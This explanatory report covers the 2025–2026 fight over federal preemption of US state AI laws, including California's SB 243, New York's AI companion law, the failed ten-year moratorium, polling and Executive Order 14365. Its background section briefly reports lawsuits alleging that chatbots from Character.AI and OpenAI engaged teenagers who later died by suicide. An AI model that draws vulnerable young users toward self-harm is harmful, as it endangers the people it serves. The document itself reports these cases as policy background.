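# Child-safety advocates against federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

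## State AI laws that protect children, and the case for and against overriding them

Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and President Donald Trump's White House have tried several times to stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws. The main opponents have included child-safety groups, parents who have lost children, and populist Republicans. The Senate rejected the first attempt, a ten-year ban, by 99 votes to 1. Since mid-2025, supporters have responded to these opponents by promising that state laws protecting children would stay in force.

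### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. *Federal Preemption* (2019), a Congressional Research Service primer written by Sykes and Vanatko for members of Congress, traces the doctrine to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over any state law to the contrary. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing a clause that describes the state laws it overrides. Courts can also infer preemption where no clause covers the case, and the primer describes two ways this happens. In field preemption, federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add anything. In conflict preemption, a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to do.

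A federal law that specifies which state laws it overrides can still override others by implication, including laws it expressly exempts. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out an injured driver's state-law suit over a missing airbag, even though the federal car-safety statute had a clause preserving such suits. The suit would have obstructed a federal rule that let carmakers choose among safety devices. Courts could apply the same reasoning to a federal AI law that exempts state child-safety laws.

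Preemption also varies in strength. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one but leaves stricter ones in place. A one-page guide from Duke University (2022) describes how floors are usually drafted, with an express preemption clause and a "savings clause" for stricter state rules. A federal ceiling prohibits states from setting stricter rules. A moratorium bans states from enforcing their laws for a fixed number of years, whether or not any federal rules replace them.

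### What states did while Congress did little

Both sides say there is only one federal AI safety law. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told two news summits that the Take It Down Act was "the only law in modern times regulating AI," in remarks the committee published as *We Must Do Both*. The act gives people the right to have platforms remove sexual images of them that were made or shared without their consent, but it sets no rules for how chatbots talk to children.

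Part of the reason is that Cruz believes Congress did well to leave the early internet mostly alone and should do the same with AI. Another part is deadlock, which extends beyond AI. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill about social media and other platforms, passed the Senate in 2024, but the House never voted on it.

State legislatures moved faster than Congress. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that by June 2025 Utah had barred mental-health chatbots from advertising to users, several states required AI companions to disclose that they are not human, and many had outlawed AI-generated pornographic deepfakes, including those of children. A year later, Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found states still legislating on chatbots and children while Congress had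 stalled. By then, state lawmakers had retreated from broader bills, such as those on bias in AI systems, which governors thought too hard on the industry.

The deaths of teenagers prompted much of the chatbot legislation. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued its maker, OpenAI.

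California responded with Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet "a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

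Some of the duties apply regardless of the user's age. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content, and it must publish the details of that protocol. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. From July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made.

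When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is interacting with AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor toward sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

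These requirements are modest. An earlier version also required regular outside audits, according to a California Assembly bill analysis, but legislators dropped them. The rules for minors depend on the operator knowing a user's age, and the law does not require operators to check. Still, SB 243 is a difficult case for any promised exemption, for two reasons. First, it specifically regulates AI, unlike a generally applicable law such as a ban on deceptive practices, which covers conduct whatever the technology. Second, its most important protection for suicidal teenagers, the crisis protocol, also covers adults.

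### The case for one national rule

The most common argument for overriding state laws is about cost. David Sacks, the venture investor whom Trump made AI and crypto czar, wrote on X in December 2025 of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes, often in contradiction with each other". In the same post, which MRC Free Speech America (2025) quoted, Sacks said there were more than a thousand state AI bills, though companies have to comply only with those that pass. The worry is still reasonable. If many states copied SB 243 with small changes, working out whether a product is a "companion chatbot" in each state would cost companies more than providing the notices.

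Sacks also argued that a model developed in one state, trained in a second, run in a third and delivered over national networks is "clearly interstate commerce", which the framers meant the federal government to regulate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise told a House hearing in testimony on "AI at a Crossroads" that the Constitution gives Congress the lead in removing barriers to trade between states. This is a good argument that Congress has the *power* to act, but it fits laws on how companies build models better than it fits SB 243, which applies to an operator serving users in California and contains no rules about training. Sacks seemed to accept something like this distinction, since the post left states free to regulate for child safety.

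Supporters of preemption answer the charge that it favors large companies by pointing to small firms. At a Senate hearing covered by Roll Call (2025), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that differing state laws give more power to large companies, which can afford to comply. The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, called the patchwork "a complete barrier to entry" for firms on small budgets. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI Provision* includes that statement among a dozen or so, with endorsements from manufacturers, retailers, chambers of commerce and the Club for Growth. Perhaps the most careful version there came from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who wanted AI regulation that was consistent and based on evidence, and thought a temporary pause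 on state rules was the best chance of getting it.

Supporters of preemption also cite competition with China. Cruz warned that if China wins the AI race, the technology will become a tool of "global surveillance and control". In *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Texas Tribune, 2025), Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the tech industry, said a fractured system "will only slow us down". Cruz cites Europe as evidence that regulation decides such races. He says the American and EU economies were the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50% larger because Europe regulated the internet heavily and the United States did not. But he also credits the shale boom for the gap, and the comparison cannot show how much of technology's contribution came from regulation.

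Sacks also made an argument aimed at conservatives. California, Colorado and Illinois were already trying to penalize "algorithmic discrimination" by AI, and he argued that such states, with their market power, would end up setting the rules for everyone, so red states' attempts to protect conservatives from biased AI would do little good. Trump put the case for preemption more briefly, declaring in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company* reported.

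### Three kinds of opponent

The best organized opponents of preemption are national advocacy groups, including Common Sense Media, which rates films, apps and games for parents, Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, and Encode, which began as a youth movement on AI policy. They argue that states act where Congress stalls. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and the ban "a giant gift to the AI industry" in his *Statement on House Vote to Advance Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation* (2025), issued the day the House passed the ten-year moratorium. He wrote that Congress had done nothing about AI companions and would now stop the only legislatures that had acted.

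In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general from both parties also wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws, citing scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with children, according to their national association, NAAG (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

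ParentsSOS, a group of families who blame online harms for their children's deaths, joined Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and 18 other organizations in a December 2025 letter to Trump, which the Institute for Family Studies published as *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). That week, parents had gathered at the National Gallery in Washington to project messages against preemption and tell their children's stories. The letter argues that the federal government failed these families for years while social media grew, so they went to state capitals and won "hard-fought, basic protections." If Congress cancels those protections before passing its own, the letter argues, children will lack such protections in the meantime.

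Cruz and the parents both point to the twenty years in which the federal government left internet companies alone. Cruz credits that approach with producing the world's leading technology industry, while the parents blame it for the harm to their children. These accounts are compatible. Cruz does not deny that social media hurt children, and he has sponsored a bill to keep those under 13 off it. But his account gives no reason to think that a national child-safety rule for chatbots would arrive sooner than the one for social media has.

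Republican leaders need the votes of populist and social conservatives, whose reasons for opposing preemption are the most varied. One reason is states' rights. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, could not "imagine destroying federalism" for ten years, The Daily BS (2025) reported. Another reason is distrust of large technology companies. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri describing AI in general as working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren* (2025), a news report reposted by the blog intuitivefred888, places Stephen Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the same side as the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida wanted to keep the power to protect residents and their free speech. Some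 in this camp also fear that a later Democratic administration would take control of any federal rules Republicans write.

The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, connects these conservatives to the child-safety groups. It signs the same letters and commissioned several of the polls below.

These allies do not all want the same thing. The December letter asked for a strong federal standard that "does not tie the hands of states", meaning a minimum that states could exceed. The institute has opposed preemption "without a federal standard in place", which leaves open what it would accept with one. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has drafted a large federal AI bill whose full title includes a promise to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", which suggests she is not strictly committed to states' rights. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer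 and Trump ally, said in the South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs* that companies wanting preemption must first deal with "children, conservatives, communities, and creators". So everyone in the coalition could oppose a moratorium that offered nothing in return, but a substantial offer would be much more likely to divide them.

### What the pollsters asked

Opponents of preemption often cite the finding that Americans reject it by about 3 to 1. It comes from two YouGov surveys for the Institute for Family Studies, the June 2025 one already mentioned and one in November, which the institute reported in *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* (the NDAA is the yearly defense bill). Other opponents have commissioned their own polls. Echelon Insights conducted the one in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI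 Laws* (2025), and Tavern Research produced the *National AI Toplines* (2025) for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of the large platforms, published a poll just after the executive order.

On the other side, the industry association TechNet commissioned two Morning Consult polls, a *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) in June and a *National Tracking Poll* (2025) in November. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university center that takes no side in the dispute.

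| Sponsor and date | Sample | Choice put to respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | 1,022 voters | A budget-bill provision stopping states from regulating AI for ten years | 59% oppose |
| TechNet, June 2025 | 2,065 registered voters | One national AI development policy, or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% not sure |
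| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 1,000 voters | A provision in a military spending bill that "would block states from regulating" AI | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% not sure |
| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | Same choice as in June | 71% national, 29% states |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52% yes, 35% no, 12% not sure |
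| Tech Oversight Project, January 2026 | About 1,800 people | States should be able to pass AI laws, or "should be prohibited" from doing so | 57% able, 24% prohibited, 18% not sure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Whether federal or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI | 52% federal, 15% state, 33% not sure |

Three of these polls, all from November 2025, seem to point in opposite directions, mostly because of their wording. The Institute for Family Studies asked about blocking states' rules without mentioning federal rules to replace them. TechNet asked people to choose between one national policy and fifty state mandates, and didn't let them choose both or say they were unsure. It repeated the question in each survey after a series of statements about startups, China and fragmented laws, and support for a national policy rose to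 76% in June and 75% in November. Common Sense Media's poll also had loaded items. In one, 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

A poll sponsored by a party to the dispute can still be good evidence of how people answer its question, but it cannot show how they would have answered the other side's, and the sponsor is free to publish only the results that help it. Repeated results partly make up for these limits. Three polling firms working for three different opponents of preemption all found majorities against stopping the states, and TechNet got the same 71% twice. The two sides' results are also compatible, since 73% of respondents in the Common Sense Media poll wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Annenberg's figures fit too, because a respondent can want the federal government to lead without wanting the states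 to stop.

The Demand Progress poll came closest to presenting the real choice, between a federal minimum that states could exceed and a single standard that they could not. Of those who answered, 53% preferred the minimum and 34% the single standard. Republicans preferred the single standard, 46% to 38%. By that point, however, respondents had been asked a series of questions about Trump, Democratic leaders and the defense bill, and about a third of the original sample was no longer answering.

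Other surveys also found limited Republican opposition to preemption. In the institute's November poll, 43% of Trump voters opposed it, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. In a survey experiment for the institute, Toscano and Stone told each of nearly 6,200 respondents a hypothetical candidate's party and position on preemption. Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support in strongly Republican states, but not in other states. In the same survey, about 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, while only 52% to 59% sided with the states in the opponents' polls in the table. A politician could support such liability by defending state laws or by passing a federal one. No poll question in the table covered a preemption bill that exempted child-safety laws, which is what the White House and its allies came to propose.

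### What an exemption would have to settle

Hardly anyone in this dispute argues against protecting children. The disagreement is over whether the promised exemption would protect state child-safety laws. An exemption limited to generally applicable laws would not cover SB 243, which specifically regulates AI. If the exemption covers laws "for minors", a company can argue that it excludes SB 243's crisis protocol, which protects users of every age. Broader wording might save the whole law, but it would also leave more of the patchwork of state AI laws in place, making the measure less useful to the companies asking for it. Under *Geier*, a court could still find a conflict with federal law, even if the exemption is well drafted.

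Someone also has to decide which state laws are exempt. Congress can write a definition and leave judges to apply it, or federal officials can choose which laws to challenge. The choice matters to states because a legislature that cannot tell in advance whether its bill is exempt may weaken or drop it, even without a court ruling against it.

The last disagreement is over which federal protections would justify overriding state laws. In June 2026, Stan reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (2026) that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against digital replicas. Such a package could be enough for Davis if it covered the right subjects. The signatories of the December letter would want to know whether states could still act on new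 harms that no federal bill had foreseen.

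## The ten-year moratorium of 2025 and its failed child-safety exemption

The first attempt to override state AI laws was a section of about 450 words in a budget bill more than a thousand pages long. The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the AI section was there.

The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the text, which would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have covered existing laws as well as new ones, and its definitions were very broad. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produced a score, classification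 or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the progressive Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) argued that such definitions could cover virtually any computational tool.

States could still enforce provisions that carried a criminal penalty, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children. They could enforce any other law only if it met all three of the following conditions. Its main purpose and effect had to be helping people deploy AI, it could place no substantive requirement on AI that it did not also place on comparable non-AI systems (unless federal law already imposed that requirement), and any fees it charged had to be reasonable. Chatbot safety laws would fail this test because they put duties on AI companies and do nothing to speed adoption.

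### From a ban to a funding condition

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, too few to overcome a filibuster. Budget reconciliation let them pass the bill by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that are not really about the budget. Any senator can object to such a provision. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid, and waiving the ruling takes 60 votes. A plain ban on enforcing state laws spends no money, and the House version would probably have broken the rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

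In June, Ted Cruz's committee turned the ban into a condition on a grant. The Senate bill added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, the federal broadband program already worth about $42 billion. A state that wanted a share of the new money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Supporters now called this a "temporary pause". According to Axios (2025), the new text also set aside $25 million for AI infrastructure agreements, which helped give the provision the budgetary effect it needed.

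The Senate rewrite let states refuse the moratorium, at least on paper, but it placed tighter limits on states that accepted, because the committee had dropped the exception for criminal laws. Utah had recently extended its definition of child sexual abuse material to include AI-generated images. Alvarez warned that the Senate text could have blocked that law too.

The parliamentarian approved the provision on June 21 but then reopened the review. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian wanted a rewrite because senators disagreed about how much money the condition covered. On June 27, the parliamentarian ruled that the provision could stay if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

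Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that the text would still let the Commerce Department take back a state's existing broadband money if the state accepted any of the new money and then enforced an AI law. Split evenly among fifty states, the new fund would provide $10 million per state and the existing program almost $850 million, so a state could risk losing far more than it gained. Cruz's office replied that nobody had to take the new money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the Commerce Secretary could force states to take it by refusing to approve their broadband plans.

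Arnold and Bullock (2025) warned in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, written for the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, that states could face lawsuits from AI companies as well as the loss of federal money. The funding condition said states may not "enforce" AI laws, which is how Congress writes prohibitions. Courts had let companies sue to block state enforcement under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could therefore probably ask a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable, or raise the moratorium as a defense if the state sued.

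### The campaign against the moratorium

Child-safety groups started organizing before the House voted. On May 21, Common Sense Media (2025) and three allies released a letter in which 77 organizations warned that the moratorium would stop states from acting on "hyper-sexualized AI companions" and social media algorithms. By June 17, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition to the Senate, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025).

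Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to senators. Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI over her son's death, wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

State officials in both parties opposed the moratorium. In a joint letter, 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent came out against it. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. The governors probably mattered more than the petition. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, only four Republican senators had to join them, and a Republican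 senator can't easily dismiss a Republican governor as an enemy of the president's agenda.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn was the most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. She wanted to protect state child-safety laws and her own state's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz announced a deal.

The Blackburn-Cruz amendment cut the moratorium from ten years to five and rewrote the exemption for generally applicable laws to include a list of examples. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a statement from the Democratic side, quotes the list: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, followed by bodies of common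 law, the rules that judges develop case by case.

These laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it, and only to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes" of the law. The earlier Senate text had exempted generally applicable laws without any such test. The new wording named more kinds of law but made it harder for each of them to qualify for the exemption.

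Whether the burden test applied to child-safety laws at all depended partly on a comma. Arnold and Bullock's *The AI Moratorium* (2025), which the institute published that same night, noted that a comma separated the test from the list before it. This suggested that the test applied to every item on the list and not just to the last one, common law. The paper added that it made little sense to test only common law, because a general body of law is unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, while a statute about AI easily could.

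The remaining edits were small. One widened a separate exemption for laws that streamline permits and procurement, and another made clear that any fees under an exempt law had to be reasonable and apply to AI on the same terms as other systems.

### New York's companion law under the exemption

New York had enacted a law on AI companions on May 9, 2025, to take effect that November. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation on personal matters. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to a crisis service. They must also tell users that the companion is not human, at the start of an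 interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

Suppose New York had accepted some of the $500 million, and its attorney general had then sued a company whose AI companion had no suicide protocol. The company could have raised the moratorium as a defense. New York's law clearly regulates AI systems, so the state would have needed the exemption.

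The company could first argue that this is not a child-safety law. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out a suicide provision that covers users of every age, as SB 243's crisis protocol does. New York could answer, and a judge might well accept, that teenagers are among those users and that a law can pertain to child safety without being only about children.

New York would find it harder to show that its law is generally applicable. The exemption listed child-safety laws only as examples of generally applicable laws, and New York's law applies only to AI. New York's best reply is that the text let exempt laws "address" AI, and that two senators were unlikely to have negotiated over a list that protected nothing new.

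Even if New York won on both points, it would face the burden test. The law puts all of its costs on AI companies and none on a pen-pal service whose users confide the same thoughts to human strangers, so the company could call the burden disproportionate. New York could reply that a notice and a hotline referral are cheap. That is a good argument that the burden isn't "undue", but it does little to show that the burden isn't "disproportionate", and the law had to avoid both. The company might also argue that rules written only for AI serve no "broader" purpose, though preventing suicide seems broad enough.

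New York would have had to win every one of these arguments, and it would probably have lost. Even a victory could have taken years, and the moratorium was to last five. California's SB 243 would have had a better claim to be about child safety because it has separate rules for minors, but it would have met the same objections on the other points. A suit under an ordinary consumer-protection law over deceptive advertising to teenagers would have been much safer.

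### Did the deal protect children?

Child-safety groups rejected the compromise within a day. James Steyer of Common Sense Media (2025) said that Blackburn and Cruz had written it "without our input" and that it was meant to undo states' progress on protecting children from social media and AI, although his group had worked with both senators for years on federal child-safety bills. Cantwell argued that states and parents would have to prove that a law placed no undue burden on a technology company. More than 130 organizations argued in a letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, that many of these laws burden AI by design because they respond to harms from AI and algorithms.

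Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, disagreed with the Institute for Law & AI. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, he argued that the expanded exemption made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive. The two positions overlap, because Arnold and Bullock accepted that the new text could exempt some laws aimed at AI. A law like New York's might have had almost no chance under the earlier text and still have been likely to lose under the compromise, even with somewhat better odds.

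Adam Thierer defended the deal on different grounds in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. He wrote that the list only clarified "what was already true", because the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws. He expected states to stretch the exemption and pass AI rules under other names. But if the list added nothing, the critics were right that it did not protect laws written specifically for AI. Cruz's committee had described the exempt laws in June as "tech-neutral". On that reading, the deal protected children through general laws but left the new chatbot laws subject to the moratorium.

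Cruz told the Senate that the agreement "protected kids" and creative artists, that Trump had called it "terrific", and that "outside interests" had opposed it. He blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but did not mention the Republican governors or explain how a law like New York's would pass the burden test.

### Why Blackburn withdrew

Blackburn was a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, and Cruz chaired the committee that could advance it. She agreed to the compromise partly because she thought it would improve the bill's chances, according to a Politico report cited in *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The newsletter also says she changed her mind because of an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which advocacy groups circulated to Senate leaders on June 30.

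Populist conservatives were pressing Blackburn at the same time. At 8 a.m. that Monday, the lawyer Mike Davis phoned Stephen Bannon and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. Davis called the compromise "worse than the original", a defensible reading given the new burden test. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, published by The Verge, that the two men spent the day attacking it as "AI amnesty". By Davis's count, 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also called Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she backed out.

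By about 8 p.m., Blackburn had withdrawn from the deal. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible, but Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since the lawyers had found a flaw in the part of the deal she cared about most, and Bannon and Davis made it politically risky for her to ignore.

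She explained that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*. In a statement Alvarez quotes, she also said Congress could not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. She was therefore open to overriding state laws if Congress acted first, a position that became important in the 2026 negotiations.

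### The 99–1 vote

That night, Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. Two other Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, already opposed the moratorium, and Susan Collins of Maine then signed on to the amendment. Those four Republicans and all the Democrats made 51 votes.

Trump could still have rallied the other Republicans. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reported that Davis had been urging him and his staff to stay out of the dispute, against pressure from David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lobbyists expected a statement from Trump at 1 a.m., but none came. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision.

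Cruz voted to strike the moratorium too. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported his earlier warning that any Republican who did so would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, was the only senator to vote against striking it. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays Chilson's account that a nearly unanimous vote let Republicans save face once the moratorium was going to lose, so the vote was not a real test of opinion.

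That account is plausible, so the tally is poor evidence of what the other 48 Republicans who voted to strike thought of the moratorium. Cruz believed the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. Even Steyer acknowledged that only hours earlier it had looked as though it might survive. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, denied that almost all senators were against banning state AI laws, and blamed the defeat on bad drafting and the workarounds needed to satisfy the budget rules. Transformer guessed that a moratorium covering only state laws on extreme AI risks would have passed.

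Still, the vote was a defeat for the moratorium's supporters. Without Trump's public backing, Republicans were unwilling to vote for it publicly, even with a five-year limit and a promise to protect children. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, said within days that he would keep trying, and in November House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill. Outside reconciliation, however, such a measure would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

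## The December 2025 executive order and the reach of its child-safety exemption

On November 18, 2025, Trump asked Congress to put a single federal AI standard in the annual defense bill, the NDAA, or to pass it separately. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so legislators often attach measures that would have trouble passing alone. But the bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and the opponents of the summer's moratorium objected again. In early December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would look for another way to pass the standard, and the defense bill went ahead without preemption. Seven months later, WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, still thought that overriding state AI laws would take "bipartisan compromise".

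The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, and the draft leaked in the same week as Trump's appeal to Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* compared the draft with the final version and found the passages on listing burdensome state laws and cutting broadband money largely unchanged. The draft had criticized a California law on AI safety disclosures, but the law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the final order mentioned none of California's AI laws from 2024 and 2025. The final order also added a list of subjects, beginning with child safety, on which the White House would not ask Congress to override the states.

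### What Sacks promised

David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, made the promise publicly on December 8, three days before the signing. "Preemption would not apply to generally applicable state laws," he wrote on X, citing as examples laws that require online platforms to protect children from predators and sexually explicit material. On those terms, a state could keep a law that covers all platforms but could not count on keeping SB 243 or New York's AI companion law. The offer resembled the one Cruz and Blackburn had made in June but omitted its burden test.

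At the signing, Sacks told reporters that the administration would push back on the most onerous state laws but would not oppose "kid safety" measures. That phrase sounds broader than the X post, and a parent could reasonably have assumed that it covered chatbot laws, which were the child-safety laws in the news. But it could equally refer to the general laws in the X post. Neither remark binds the Justice Department or the Commerce Department, and Sacks has since left his role.

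### How the order puts pressure on states

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but it can direct federal officials to sue states, attach conditions to some grants, issue regulations or ask Congress for legislation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses all four methods.

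Section 3 created the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy. That policy is to sustain American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework", so almost any law that costs an AI company money could be inconsistent with it. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The Attorney General set up the unit on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Justice Department's founding memo repeats the order's mandate nearly word for word.

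Section 4 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and name those the task force should consider challenging. The list had to include at least the laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may force companies to disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution. SB 243 could plausibly fall into the second group because it requires companies to publish and report information. California could reply that courts often let governments require plain factual disclosures from businesses, and it might well win.

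A state could also lose federal money even if no court struck down its law. Section 5 makes states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal broadband program. These funds were left over after the administration cut the cost of building the networks. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) put the amount at stake at $21 billion, half the program. Trump also told every federal agency to consider attaching similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant ran.

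Two other provisions rely on regulators. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The administration's main example of such a law is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The theory that these laws compel deception fits chatbot safety laws badly, because a chatbot that refuses to describe suicide methods to a teenager withholds true information without deceiving anyone.

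### Where the exemption applies

The child-safety exemption appears in Section 8, which requires two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for Congress. Under Section 8(b), that recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" child safety protections. Section 8(b) also exempts state laws on data centers, apart from general permitting reforms, and on state governments' own use of AI.

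This wording is better for states than the wording of Sacks's post. It refers to "State AI laws", so a law written specifically for AI can qualify. The phrase "relating to" is broad enough to cover SB 243's rules for minors, and might also cover the law's crisis protocol, which applies to users of all ages.

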